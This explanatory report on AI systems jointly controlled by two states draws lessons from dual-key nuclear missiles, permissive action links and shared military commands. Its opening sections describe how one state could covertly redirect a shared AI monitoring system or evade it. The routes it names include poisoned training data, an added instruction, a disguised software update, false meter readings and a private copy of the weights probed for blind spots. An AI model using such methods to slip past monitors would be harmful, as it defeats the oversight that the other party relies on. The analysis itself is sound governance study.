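# AI decision systems controlled jointly by two states

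## What does it mean for one AI system to answer to two states?

A jointly controlled AI decision system is one that two states own together and that makes or carries out decisions for both. No government has disclosed one. The nearest precedents are military, especially the "dual-key" nuclear missiles of the Cold War, which neither of two allied states could fire alone. Joint AI projects so far exist only as proposals.

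Two states that jointly control an AI system must each ask whether it will do what it should, as any owner would, and whether the other state has secretly arranged for it to do something else.

A principal is a party that a system acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The term comes from the law of agency. A joint system has two states as its principals. Since a state can give instructions only through its officials, the two governments also have to decide in advance which officials' instructions the system should follow.

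Co-ownership means that both states hold legal title to the system and neither may sell, replace or retire it alone. Title is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't give either state physical possession of the computers. The host state, where the computers are located, will usually have custody of them, meaning that it possesses and guards them.

Redirecting a system means changing its goals, whom it acts against or which rules it follows. A veto is the power to block an action by withholding consent. Under joint consent, also called two-of-two, an action needs the approval of both states, so each has a veto. The default is what the system does when the states disagree or one does not answer.

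In a hypothetical example, states A and B have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, the long computations in which thousands of chips adjust a model's numbers until it performs well. They co-own a system that monitors AI data centres in both countries. It uses power readings, chip logs and inspectors' reports to estimate what each centre is doing, and can order any of them to suspend a training run. A would redirect the system by making it overlook A's centres or throttle only B's. The system would still be running, and B's officials might see only normal readings.

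When each state has a veto, the value of that veto depends on what happens by default if they don't agree. Suppose the monitor refers doubtful cases to both governments, and it flags a training run in B. If runs continue unless both states agree to suspend them, B can keep training by refusing to agree. If flagged runs stay suspended until both states agree to release them, A can keep B's centre idle by not responding.

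### Five powers inside the word "control"

Someone who says that a state controls an AI system may have any of five powers in mind.

| Power | What it allows | In the monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Putting the system into service, or back into service after a halt | Resuming checks after a shutdown |
| Stop | Halting the system | Ending monitoring in both countries |
| Instruct | Giving it tasks within its existing rules | Asking for a check on one centre tonight |
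| Change | Altering its model, rules or software | Raising the size limit for some centres |
| Copy | Taking a duplicate that works elsewhere | Running a private version of the monitor |

A state can hold one of these powers without the others. A technician at the main switch can stop the monitor without being able to give it orders, and an official with a login can give it orders but not alter its software. Instructing can also become a way of redirecting. If A's officials ask every night for a check on B's centres and nobody asks for one on A's, each request is within the rules, but B did not agree to the overall pattern.

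Copying is easy to underrate because it leaves the joint system untouched. With a private copy of the monitor, A could test patterns of chip activity until it found some that the copy failed to flag, then use them in its real centres. It could also retrain the copy for purposes B never approved, and stopping the original would not prevent this. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download, are already in a similar position. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), cites a 2024 US government report on how users can modify and run such models without the developer's knowledge or control.

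### Where a state could take hold

A state that wanted one of these powers without the other's agreement would need some point at which to act on the system. The main ones, roughly in the order in which builders and operators meet them, are these:

- Training data are the examples from which a model learns. If A supplies records that label its own kind of data centre harmless, the finished model may pass over such centres even though nobody tampers with it afterwards.
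- Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and they determine how the model behaves. Whoever has a usable copy can run or alter the model.
- Instructions are the commands that operators give to a finished model, including standing rules that apply to every task. One added line could exempt a list of sites.
- Software updates replace parts of the ordinary programs around the model, which collect readings and pass on results. An update that looks like a repair could also move a threshold.
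- Computers and power are the chips, buildings and electricity on which everything else runs. The host state can cut the supply, and its engineers can reach the machines.
- Incoming data are what the system receives once it is at work. False meter readings from A's centres could lead an untouched model to clear them.
- The channel that carries out decisions consists of the network links, equipment and people that turn an output into an action. A suspension order achieves nothing if A's operators ignore it, and a forged order could reach B's centres although the system never issued it.

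Securing the model is therefore not enough. False readings or a blocked order would let A's centres evade the monitor even if the weights, instructions and software stayed exactly as the two states agreed. Each state also has physical control over some of these points, whatever the two have signed. The meters in A's centres are on A's soil, those in B's centres are on B's, and the monitor's own computers must also be in some country's territory.

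### Stopping and redirecting

If A may not redirect the system alone, every change to its aims, targets or rules needs B's consent. If A may not stop it alone, the system keeps running until B agrees to a halt. Both bans give each state a veto, but only the second prevents a state that has discovered cheating from stopping the system on its own.

Suppose B learns that A has broken the ban on unilateral redirection by making the monitor skip three of A's largest centres for a month. If unilateral stopping is also banned, B needs A's consent to halt the system, and A has no reason to give it because A gains from the arrangement. Meanwhile, B's own centres remain subject to orders from a system B no longer trusts. A single-state halt, or one-of-two rule, would allow either state to stop the system alone, so B could halt it without A's consent.

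Allowing a halt carries a risk, because A could halt the monitor the night before starting a forbidden run. But B would then know that monitoring had ended and could respond, whereas after a successful redirection B may know nothing and go on obeying the system. A halt also deprives both states of the system, while a redirected system keeps working for one of them with the other's apparent approval.

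The distinction between stopping the system and redirecting it blurs when only part of the system is switched off. Switching off only the part of the monitor that watches A's centres is a stop to an engineer, but to B it is a redirection, because the rest of the monitor now acts against B alone. One state can safely hold a right to stop the system only if that right covers the whole system or a part that both states agreed on beforehand.

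### Treaties and borrowed systems

Two national systems bound by a treaty differ from a joint system because each answers to only one state. A and B would each use their own monitor to watch their own data centres, and the treaty would set out what each must check. A could rewrite its monitor at any time, and B would have to rely on finding out and retaliating. A joint system should make it impossible for A to rewrite the monitor without B. However, under the treaty, B's monitor still works if A corrupts its own. Co-ownership gives A access to the system that gives orders to B's centres, so it is not obviously safer.

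Much of the current advice to Washington and Beijing recommends measures short of a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange enough information for each to know roughly what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with effective enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and grants that the parallel approach may not be enough.

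MacCarthy and Schonander agree and cite a precedent. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

Other analysts cited by MacCarthy and Schonander want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would have the two governments define red lines in areas such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. These plans would not require the two countries to own a system together. A joint system goes further than any of them, because under joint consent what the monitor may do in each country depends on the other's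 approval. The parallel approach avoids this dependence.

Co-ownership also differs from an arrangement in which one state owns a system and lets an ally use it. If A owned the monitor and gave B a login, B could instruct it, perhaps under a promise of consultation. But A would keep the power to start, stop, change and copy the monitor, and could withdraw B's login.

Access of this kind can end quickly. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Three days later, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos under export controls, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. The users abroad were customers, and a close ally with a written agreement might well be treated better. But it would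 still depend on the owner's goodwill and have no veto over the owner's decision.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level several times in 2026. The talks have not produced a jointly owned AI system, and the steps the two governments have announced would not create one.

The previous official dialogue on AI between the United States and China took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That meeting, in Geneva, went poorly. MacCarthy and Schonander say this was because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the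 dialogue.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

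The channel is the closest thing to a shared mechanism in these agreements, and it is still loosely defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

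Such a channel would be useful because, Xiao argues, a government that strongly distrusts another could mistake a technical failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack and have little time to tell the difference. But the two sides own separate systems, and a warning gives neither of them any of the five powers over the other's system.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing AI models as well as the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced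 AI chips to China just before the meeting. The same day, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

On 20 November, Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

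Even a detailed promise to keep humans involved would leave the question of joint control open, because a government can keep that promise using only its own people. If A's officers alone supervised the monitor and approved every order to B's data centres, humans would be in control of the monitor throughout, but B would have no say.

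## How did two states share control of one nuclear missile?

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of sixty American-built Thor nuclear missiles on British soil, in a deployment code-named Project Emily. Each missile had a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. To use one, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key. The deployment is the closest historical model of joint consent over a single machine.

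President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed to the arrangement in principle at Bermuda in March 1957. The British hoped for a step towards an independent nuclear force, while the Americans wanted more missiles to back up Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran its nuclear bombers. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik that October made the Americans want to move quickly. Meanwhile, the Labour opposition was asking how much control Macmillan's government had over American nuclear operations in Britain. In *The Other Other Missiles of October*, an archival history of the Thor missiles, Twigge and Scott (2000) found that the British government asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases.

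The British and American governments signed the Thor agreement on 22 February 1958. They would decide jointly whether to launch a missile, considering the circumstances and their NATO duty to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Shortly before the signing, Macmillan asked Eisenhower to drop two provisions. One would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and the other would have let Americans man the first squadron if British training ran late.

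### Two keys and two chains of command

Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the Thor missiles, but the United States kept control of the warheads because of a US law, the McMahon Act, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The United States paid the dollar costs, and Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites. The RAF placed three missiles at each of twenty airfields.

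Orders to fire would have travelled along two routes at once. SAC would have sent the American order through its 7th Air Division in Britain, and the Air Ministry would have sent the British one through RAF Bomber Command. Both routes ended at the squadron. A former launch officer described to Twigge and Scott what the crew then had to do:

1. Check the equipment and targeting data, and start the countdown.
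2. Pull back the shelter, raise the missile and enter the target data.
3. Load the fuel, then check the target data and valves again.
4. Switch the missile to its own power supply and top up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Receive authenticated launch codes, turn the keys and start the engine.

The British key started the Thor missile and the American key armed its warhead. With only its own key, Britain could have launched the missile but the warhead would not have exploded, and the United States could have armed the warhead but not launched it.

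Britain was responsible for assigning targets, in conjunction with the 7th Air Division, and planners included the Thors in a combined strike plan. Under the war plan of August 1962, the RAF's bombers and Thors were to attack 16 cities, 44 airfields, 10 air defence control centres and 20 missile sites. As Twigge and Scott describe them, the keys controlled only launching and arming. Washington's protection against a change of target was joint planning and the American officer on the site, who could refuse to turn the key.

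Although each state had a veto, Britain was in the stronger position because its people did nearly everything except turn the American key. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intent. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, but they find it almost inconceivable that the one American at each launch could have overridden the British veto.

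### Fifty-seven hours or fifteen minutes

The original plan would have given Washington firmer custody of the warheads by keeping them away from the missiles. American custodians would have held them in a central store and released them as a crisis deepened. But planners estimated that the Thors would take 57 hours to make ready if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, and 24 hours if they were at the four main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted and a key for each country on site, the time fell to 15 minutes.

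In early 1960 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported that the government would get only 24 hours' strategic warning of a heavy Soviet attack. On that estimate, a warhead from Lakenheath could be ready to fire only after the war had been going for more than a day. The RAF wanted the warheads fitted to the missiles, and the US senator Stuart Symington threatened to complain to Congress about the slow plan. British ministers hesitated, partly because of a remote risk that lightning might cause an explosion, but the decision in May 1960 was to fit them.

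That month Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, received a letter explaining that if a warhead was part of a missile that another country operated, the only real American control was one of the firing keys. By the same reasoning, the ally could also claim exclusive custody because it held the other key. The legal position had not changed, but in practice custody now depended on two keys instead of a locked store many miles away.

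### The strain of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, SAC moved to DEFCON 3, a raised state of alert, on 22 October 1962 and to the higher DEFCON 2 two days later. Bomber Command did not reach the British equivalent of DEFCON 3 until 27 October. American officers and British crews who shared the same missiles were therefore on different levels of alert. Canadian and American air defences also had different alert levels during the crisis.

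Normally 45 to 50 Thors could fire within 15 minutes. The number now rose to 59, all but a training missile at Feltwell in Norfolk. Twigge and Scott give a lower starting figure of 39 missiles about 30 minutes from launch, but see no significant change from normal conditions.

Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, put the missiles on full alert himself, apparently without consulting the Americans. He later said that he had tried to phone SAC but could not reach anyone. The 7th Air Division was bound to notice, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Twigge and Scott cite, found no sign that senior officials in Washington knew. At the launch sites, American officers who normally kept their keys in a safe wore them round their necks.

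Cross did not break the agreement, since only a launch required a joint decision. The keys prevented either country from launching the missiles alone, but Britain was free to bring nearly the whole force close to launch. Doing so could have had serious consequences. American leaders behaved as though the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba showed an intention to fire them, and Soviet leaders could have drawn the same conclusion about the Thors.

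Macmillan also considered keeping the Thor missiles on the ground, which RAF crews could have done without American permission. On 26 October he asked President John F. Kennedy whether it would help to immobilise them under United Nations supervision while the superpowers negotiated. Kennedy worried that "too many dismantlings" would draw attention to American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and his national security adviser told London that Kennedy thought the proposal was "not yet right". In London, the senior Foreign Office official Sir Harold Caccia argued against anything that might make Britain look like the first to give way. Macmillan dropped the idea, as Britain feared that acting alone would damage its standing in Washington.

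### How Project Emily ended

The US Air Force had agreed to pay for the Thor missiles' maintenance for five years. On 1 May 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his British counterpart that American support would end on 31 October 1964. Britain would then have had to find its own spare parts and technical support. The British minister replied that Britain would phase the missiles out. The government announced the decision in August, and the last missiles left their stations a year later.

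Twigge and Scott also found British reasons for the closure. Peter Thorneycroft, who had become defence minister by July, called the Thor expensive and said it could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon, meaning one that could survive a Soviet attack and hit back. The head of the RAF feared that keeping it would lead to cuts in the rest of Britain's nuclear force. Cross, impressed by how the missiles had performed in October, asked for a delay but did not get one. McNamara's decision was only part of the cause. It made keeping the missiles more expensive, and Britain's key gave it no say over American support. A state whose partner supplied a joint AI system would face the same risk of losing support.

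### Custody on paper

The United States also placed nuclear weapons with allies in continental Europe. By 1962 there were 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. They had a similar range to the Thor but were under the command of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. Allied aircraft carrying American bombs stood on runways, ready to take off at short notice. Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, reminded him in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that a president could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of Congress. The weapons therefore had to remain legally American wherever they were based.

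In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed hearing that custody of the weapons had, for all practical purposes, passed to the allies and that the Americans kept "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield wanted to change the law openly rather than maintain a fiction of American possession.

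A State Department official thought that many of the committee's members had gone to Europe hoping to find loose control, and Holifield acknowledged in 1962 that security had greatly improved since the trip. But the new Kennedy administration took the committee's concern seriously. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law" and stopped sending more weapons to allies until plans for better locks were under way.

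### A lock that needed a code

During the inspection, the physicist Harold Agnew had suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered such devices, later known as permissive action links (PALs), for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that opened only when someone entered a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which made the bomb usable.

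Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him that the locks would probably give decisive protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. The locks could not fully guarantee that a weapon would be useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Such a guarantee would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

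General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the locks had a purpose but warned Holifield's committee that American forces might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. The committee, which had encouraged the invention, also objected to fitting locks to weapons already wholly in American hands. Kennedy had chosen the widest of five options, with completion estimated for August 1964. The National Security Council was still pushing the work forward the following March with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

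Before the locks, an ally that overpowered the American guard would have had a usable bomb. With a lock, it would also need the code, which the Americans could keep somewhere else. Control had moved from the guard to whoever held the code. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but could not operate them, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system.

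Control of a locked weapon, however, depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency headquarters could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon. Control would then be the same as it had been before the lock was added. The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair later alleged that SAC, afraid of being unable to launch, had set the codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force replied that no such code had ever enabled a missile.

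The locks also favoured the United States. They strengthened its veto and gave the allies nothing new, although the Italian government had wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its soil. An ally could still refuse to fly its aircraft or launch its missiles, but it could not stop the United States from taking the weapons away. Kennedy agreed to remove the Jupiters from Italy and Turkey as part of the Cuban settlement, and hid the bargain from the American public and the rest of NATO, according to UNC Press' *What the U.S. gave up to avert the Cuban missile crisis*.

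### Britain chooses a promise

In the early 1980s Britain had a choice between a physical veto and a promise. American bombers had used British bases since the early Cold War under an arrangement that began informally and in the utmost secrecy, according to *American bomb in Britain* (2016). The two governments later agreed, and announced in January 1952, that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. The Thor agreement used nearly the same words but also gave British officers a key.

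In December 1979 NATO decided to modernise its medium-range nuclear weapons, and Britain agreed to take American cruise missiles. The defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that Britain had considered a dual key for the missiles at the time and rejected it, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates. In another answer in Hansard, he explained that every dual-key system had required the ally to own and operate all of the weapon except its warhead. A British force of 160 cruise missiles would have cost about £1 billion over ten years. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, told Parliament that the force could also take more than 1,000 British personnel, and that the money would be poorly spent because the joint-decision arrangements were satisfactory (Hansard).

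| Weapon | What stopped the United States from using it alone | What stopped the ally from using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | The British launch key and crew | The American arming key |
| American bombs on allied aircraft, before PALs | Allied pilots | American guards |
| The same bombs with PALs | Allied pilots | A code in American hands |
| Cruise missiles in Britain | A promise of joint decision | American ownership and crews |

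Some people who wanted the missiles were dissatisfied with the promise. One speaker in a February 1983 debate supported NATO's 1979 decision but accused ministers of failing to be frank about dual key, according to Hansard. That November, Heseltine gave a "categoric undertaking" that the missiles would not leave their base without a joint decision, Hansard records. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher also said that their use would be a joint decision, but refused to say under what circumstances she might agree to it, The Guardian (1983) reported.

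There was reason to doubt how much a promise would be worth when time was short. In October 1962 British military chiefs heard that Washington would notify London before acting against Cuba, but that this "might take the form of information rather than consultation". That assurance concerned an American attack on Cuba, not the firing of a missile from Suffolk or Berkshire, and the bases agreement was more explicit. Neither arrangement was ever tested, because no American president asked to fire cruise missiles from Britain and no one ordered the Thors to launch in war.

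### What carries over to an AI system

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, along with objections to the comparison. Critics have good reasons to object. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect and changes fast, private companies do much of the development, and governments disagree about the dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that learning why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is useful. The dual key is worth studying for this reason.

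A Thor did nothing until someone fired it, and if either officer refused to turn a key, there could be no nuclear strike. The data-centre monitor in the earlier example works continuously, so a deadlock between A and B would favour whichever of them gained from the default. If the monitor issued hundreds of orders a day, officers also could not turn two keys for each one. The Thor planners had a milder version of this problem when 57 hours proved too slow. They prepared everything in advance and left only the last step for joint approval. The owners of an AI system would face even more pressure to approve rules beforehand and let the system act within them.

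A bigger difference from the nuclear case is that AI systems can be copied. An ally that seized an American bomb would have had one bomb, and the United States could have seen that it was missing. A state that copied the monitor's model weights would have a second system without the joint controls, while the original still appeared untouched. Hatz notes that the risk from released weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A coded lock worked because having a warhead did not give the holder an easy way to make more.

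An AI system can also change in ways that a missile could not. A Thor had one purpose, and its crew could check where it was aimed. Engineers could find a faulty keyway and repair the same part in sixty missiles. But an inspector cannot tell from a model's weights whether state A has taught the monitor to overlook certain data centres. The Thor keys did not prevent retargeting, which was tolerable when both air forces planned the targets together. With a joint AI system, the main danger would be that one state redirects it.

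The more durable lessons are about how the two governments behaved. Britain had a real veto over Thor because its people performed a step the Americans could not do without, and in the 1980s it declined to pay for the same arrangement again. A state that wants more than a promise from its partner in an AI system should expect to spend similarly on staff, equipment and expertise. American custody weakened when commanders wanted faster weapons, although the law stayed the same. Legal ownership of an AI system would therefore be poor evidence of who could control it in a crisis. The October alert shows the risk of requiring joint consent only for the final action, because one state may be able to do a great deal before then.

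All these arrangements were also between allies, who planned against a common enemy and still disagreed about custody, and rivals would have more to hide from each other. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This finding bears on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". In the early 1990s China asked the United States for information to help it build its own PALs. The Clinton administration refused because it thought answering would reveal too much about the design of American weapons.

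## How do military commands serve two governments at once?

The Thor keys gave two governments a say over a single act. A shared military command makes decisions every day under one commander, so it is closer to how a joint AI system would work. Governments lend forces to such a command and keep the right to withdraw them.

A government that lends troops keeps full command of them and gives the shared commander a narrower authority called operational control. Fox (1999) explained NATO's understanding of the difference in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, an article for the British magazine The Spectator. A commander with operational control can order foreign troops to carry out a specific mission that their governments have endorsed, but cannot give them a different one.

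Many governments restrict their troops further through national caveats, which are limits on how their forces may be used. A caveat might, for example, keep troops out of a certain area or forbid them to fire unless someone fires at them first. Each contingent also has an officer who holds the "red card", the right to tell the shared command that the country cannot or will not take part in an operation. In *Comparing Caveats*, a study of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, Saideman and Auerswald (2012) point out that states have the same freedom at the highest level. Even when an enemy attacks a NATO member directly, every other member decides for itself whether, and how far, to respond with force.

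### One commander in Korea

The United States and South Korea set up the Combined Forces Command (CFC) in 1978 to defend the South against North Korea. It is the closest case of one commander answering to two governments. According to U.S. Forces Korea, the American national command there, an American four-star general leads the CFC, a South Korean four-star general is the deputy, and officers from both countries serve throughout the command.

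Although the commander is American, Washington cannot instruct the CFC alone, and neither can Seoul. Creamer (2016), in *Theater-level Command and Alliance Decision-Making Architecture in Korea*, an account by a US Army colonel, describes how guidance reaches the commander:

1. The two presidents settle the most sensitive matters.
2. Their defence ministers, who normally meet once a year, give guidance to a Military Committee or confirm its decisions.
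3. The Military Committee directs the commander. Its full session has two American members, two South Korean members and the CFC commander, who attends on behalf of the alliance. It does not count votes and decides only when both sides concur.
4. Between full sessions, one officer from each country can give the commander routine or urgent guidance.

The two-officer session exists because arranging a full meeting in a crisis could take several hours. Its American member is the senior US officer in Korea, who also commands the CFC. This general therefore agrees on the guidance as the US representative and receives it as the alliance's commander.

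That general also heads U.S. Forces Korea, which takes orders from Washington, and the United Nations Command, an American-led force that upholds the 1953 armistice. These duties could conflict in a crisis, when the general would have to calm the situation under the armistice while preparing for war as CFC commander. Washington might also want its own troops to evacuate civilians, or decide to treat the crisis as a matter between the two Koreas.

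Creamer found that American staff officers who held several posts mixed up their roles even in ordinary paperwork. Some letters to the South Korean government about United Nations Command business had the Combined Forces Command (CFC) in the signature block, and some work that Americans had done alone passed as combined work. These mistakes contributed to a South Korean belief that the CFC was really an American command.

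If the two governments disagree, the CFC may have no troops to send. U.S. Forces Korea says the CFC has operational control over more than 600,000 active-duty personnel, but Creamer explains that in peacetime the troops stay under their own governments and pass to the CFC only when both agree to release them. Even then, as the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, notes, each country's president keeps command of its troops. Without agreement, the CFC can follow its standing guidance, but Creamer warns of "paralysis" over any combined response to a new threat. By default, each country then acts with its own forces. South Korea could still defend itself, because its own Joint Chiefs of Staff run daily security and the first response to an attack.

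South Korea's president also overrode a shared commander during the Korean War, when the country's army was under the operational control of the United Nations Command. In October 1950 he ordered a South Korean corps to keep advancing across the 38th parallel, the old border with the North, over the UN commander's objections. In June 1953 he ordered army units to release prisoners of war from four of the command's camps to try to derail the armistice talks. These units were under both the UN Command and their own government, which could still give them orders directly.

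### Who should command in wartime?

South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in 1994 and now wants wartime control as well. Under the current plan, a South Korean general would command the CFC and an American would be the deputy. The commander's nationality evidently matters to both governments, even though the agreed principles, as printed by the American newsletter Inside Defense, keep a joint committee above the commander, with guidance from both capitals. American forces have never served under an ally's command in this alliance, and observers attribute some of Washington's reluctance to discomfort with the idea, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026).

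South Korea and the United States have been discussing the structure of their Combined Forces Command (CFC) for 20 years. In 2007 they agreed to dissolve it and let a South Korean command lead, with a separate American command in support. In 2018 they decided to keep the CFC. By October 2026 Seoul was aiming for a transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON) in 2028 or earlier, while General Xavier Brunson, the American commander, pointed to early 2029. He argued that changing threats called for new standards, as Bahk (2026) reported in *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay*. That year the allies assessed whether the future command was fully capable, which is the second of three stages in the review. They still set no target year and postponed the ministers' annual meeting to early 2027, according to Bahk's *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at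 early 2027 defense talks* (2026).

In early December The Korea Times reported that South Korea and the United States were exchanging preliminary views on a return to parallel commands. On 7 December South Korea's defence ministry denied that the two countries had agreed to dissolve the Combined Forces Command (CFC) and said the command structure was still undecided, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided* (2026).

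Parallel commands have no single commander. Each country commands its own forces, and the two coordinate through liaison officers and a shared planning centre, as Creamer (2020) explains in *Joint and Multinational Theater Headquarters in Korea*. Two close allies with nearly five decades of practice are considering this arrangement, partly because they cannot easily agree on who should be the single commander. The AI counterpart would be two national systems linked by a treaty.

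### Canada's two days in October 1962

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, has an American commander and a Canadian deputy. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Canadian government took two days to answer a US request to raise the alert level of its forces.

Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962 and waited six days before telling the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker. According to Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a popular history, Diefenbaker took the delay as a personal slight and refused to raise Canada's alert level. He also had a political reason to hesitate. Canada was claiming an independent foreign policy while its defences were becoming more integrated with those of the United States, according to *John Diefenbaker and Canada's Political Struggle During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chapter in a university textbook.

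Defence minister Douglas Harkness wanted Canadian units to move to "Ready State", equivalent to the American DEFCON 3. The Cabinet debated this for two days, with about half the ministers undecided, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Harkness argued that the crisis and Canada's obligations to NATO and NORAD made the alert necessary. He gained support as Soviet ships approached the American blockade and other NATO members endorsed it, and the government authorised the alert on 24 October. Time magazine concluded that the crisis had exposed a "vital hole in joint North American defense".

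After Prime Minister Diefenbaker turned him down, Harkness had the military chiefs raise readiness without waiting for formal Cabinet approval. Admiral Dyer, the maritime commander, also disagreed with Diefenbaker.

In *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'* (2010), the Canadian defence researchers Gladman and Archambault are less impressed by what the forces did. They argue that the chiefs of staff already had the means to bring all the services up to the American alert level without asking the Cabinet, and that political and military leaders too readily accepted reasons for doing nothing. The two accounts are compatible if units took quiet steps that fell short of matching the American alert. In both, Diefenbaker's refusal determined Canada's official position but did not fully determine what its forces could do.

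Canada's veto covered only Canadian forces, so it did not hold back the United States, whose forces went on alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis while the Canadian Cabinet was still talking. Canadian and American forces in NORAD were therefore at different alert levels, as were the British and American Thor crews that same week. A joint system that received Prime Minister Diefenbaker's refusal and Defence Minister Harkness's order on the same evening would have needed a rule for which one counted as Canada's answer.

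### Red cards over Kosovo

In June 1999, after nearly three months of bombing Yugoslavia, NATO was about to send troops into Kosovo. About 300 Russian soldiers were heading for the airfield at Pristina, and NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British and French airborne troops to seize it and keep the Russians out. The British general in charge on the ground, Sir Mike Jackson, did not send them. He reportedly told Clark, "I'm not going to start World War Three for you." Newsweek published the remark, and Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls World War Three Moment in Kosovo* repeats it. Forces News' *Obituary former British Army chief General Sir Mike Jackson dies aged 80* describes an order to block the runway, which Jackson judged too risky.

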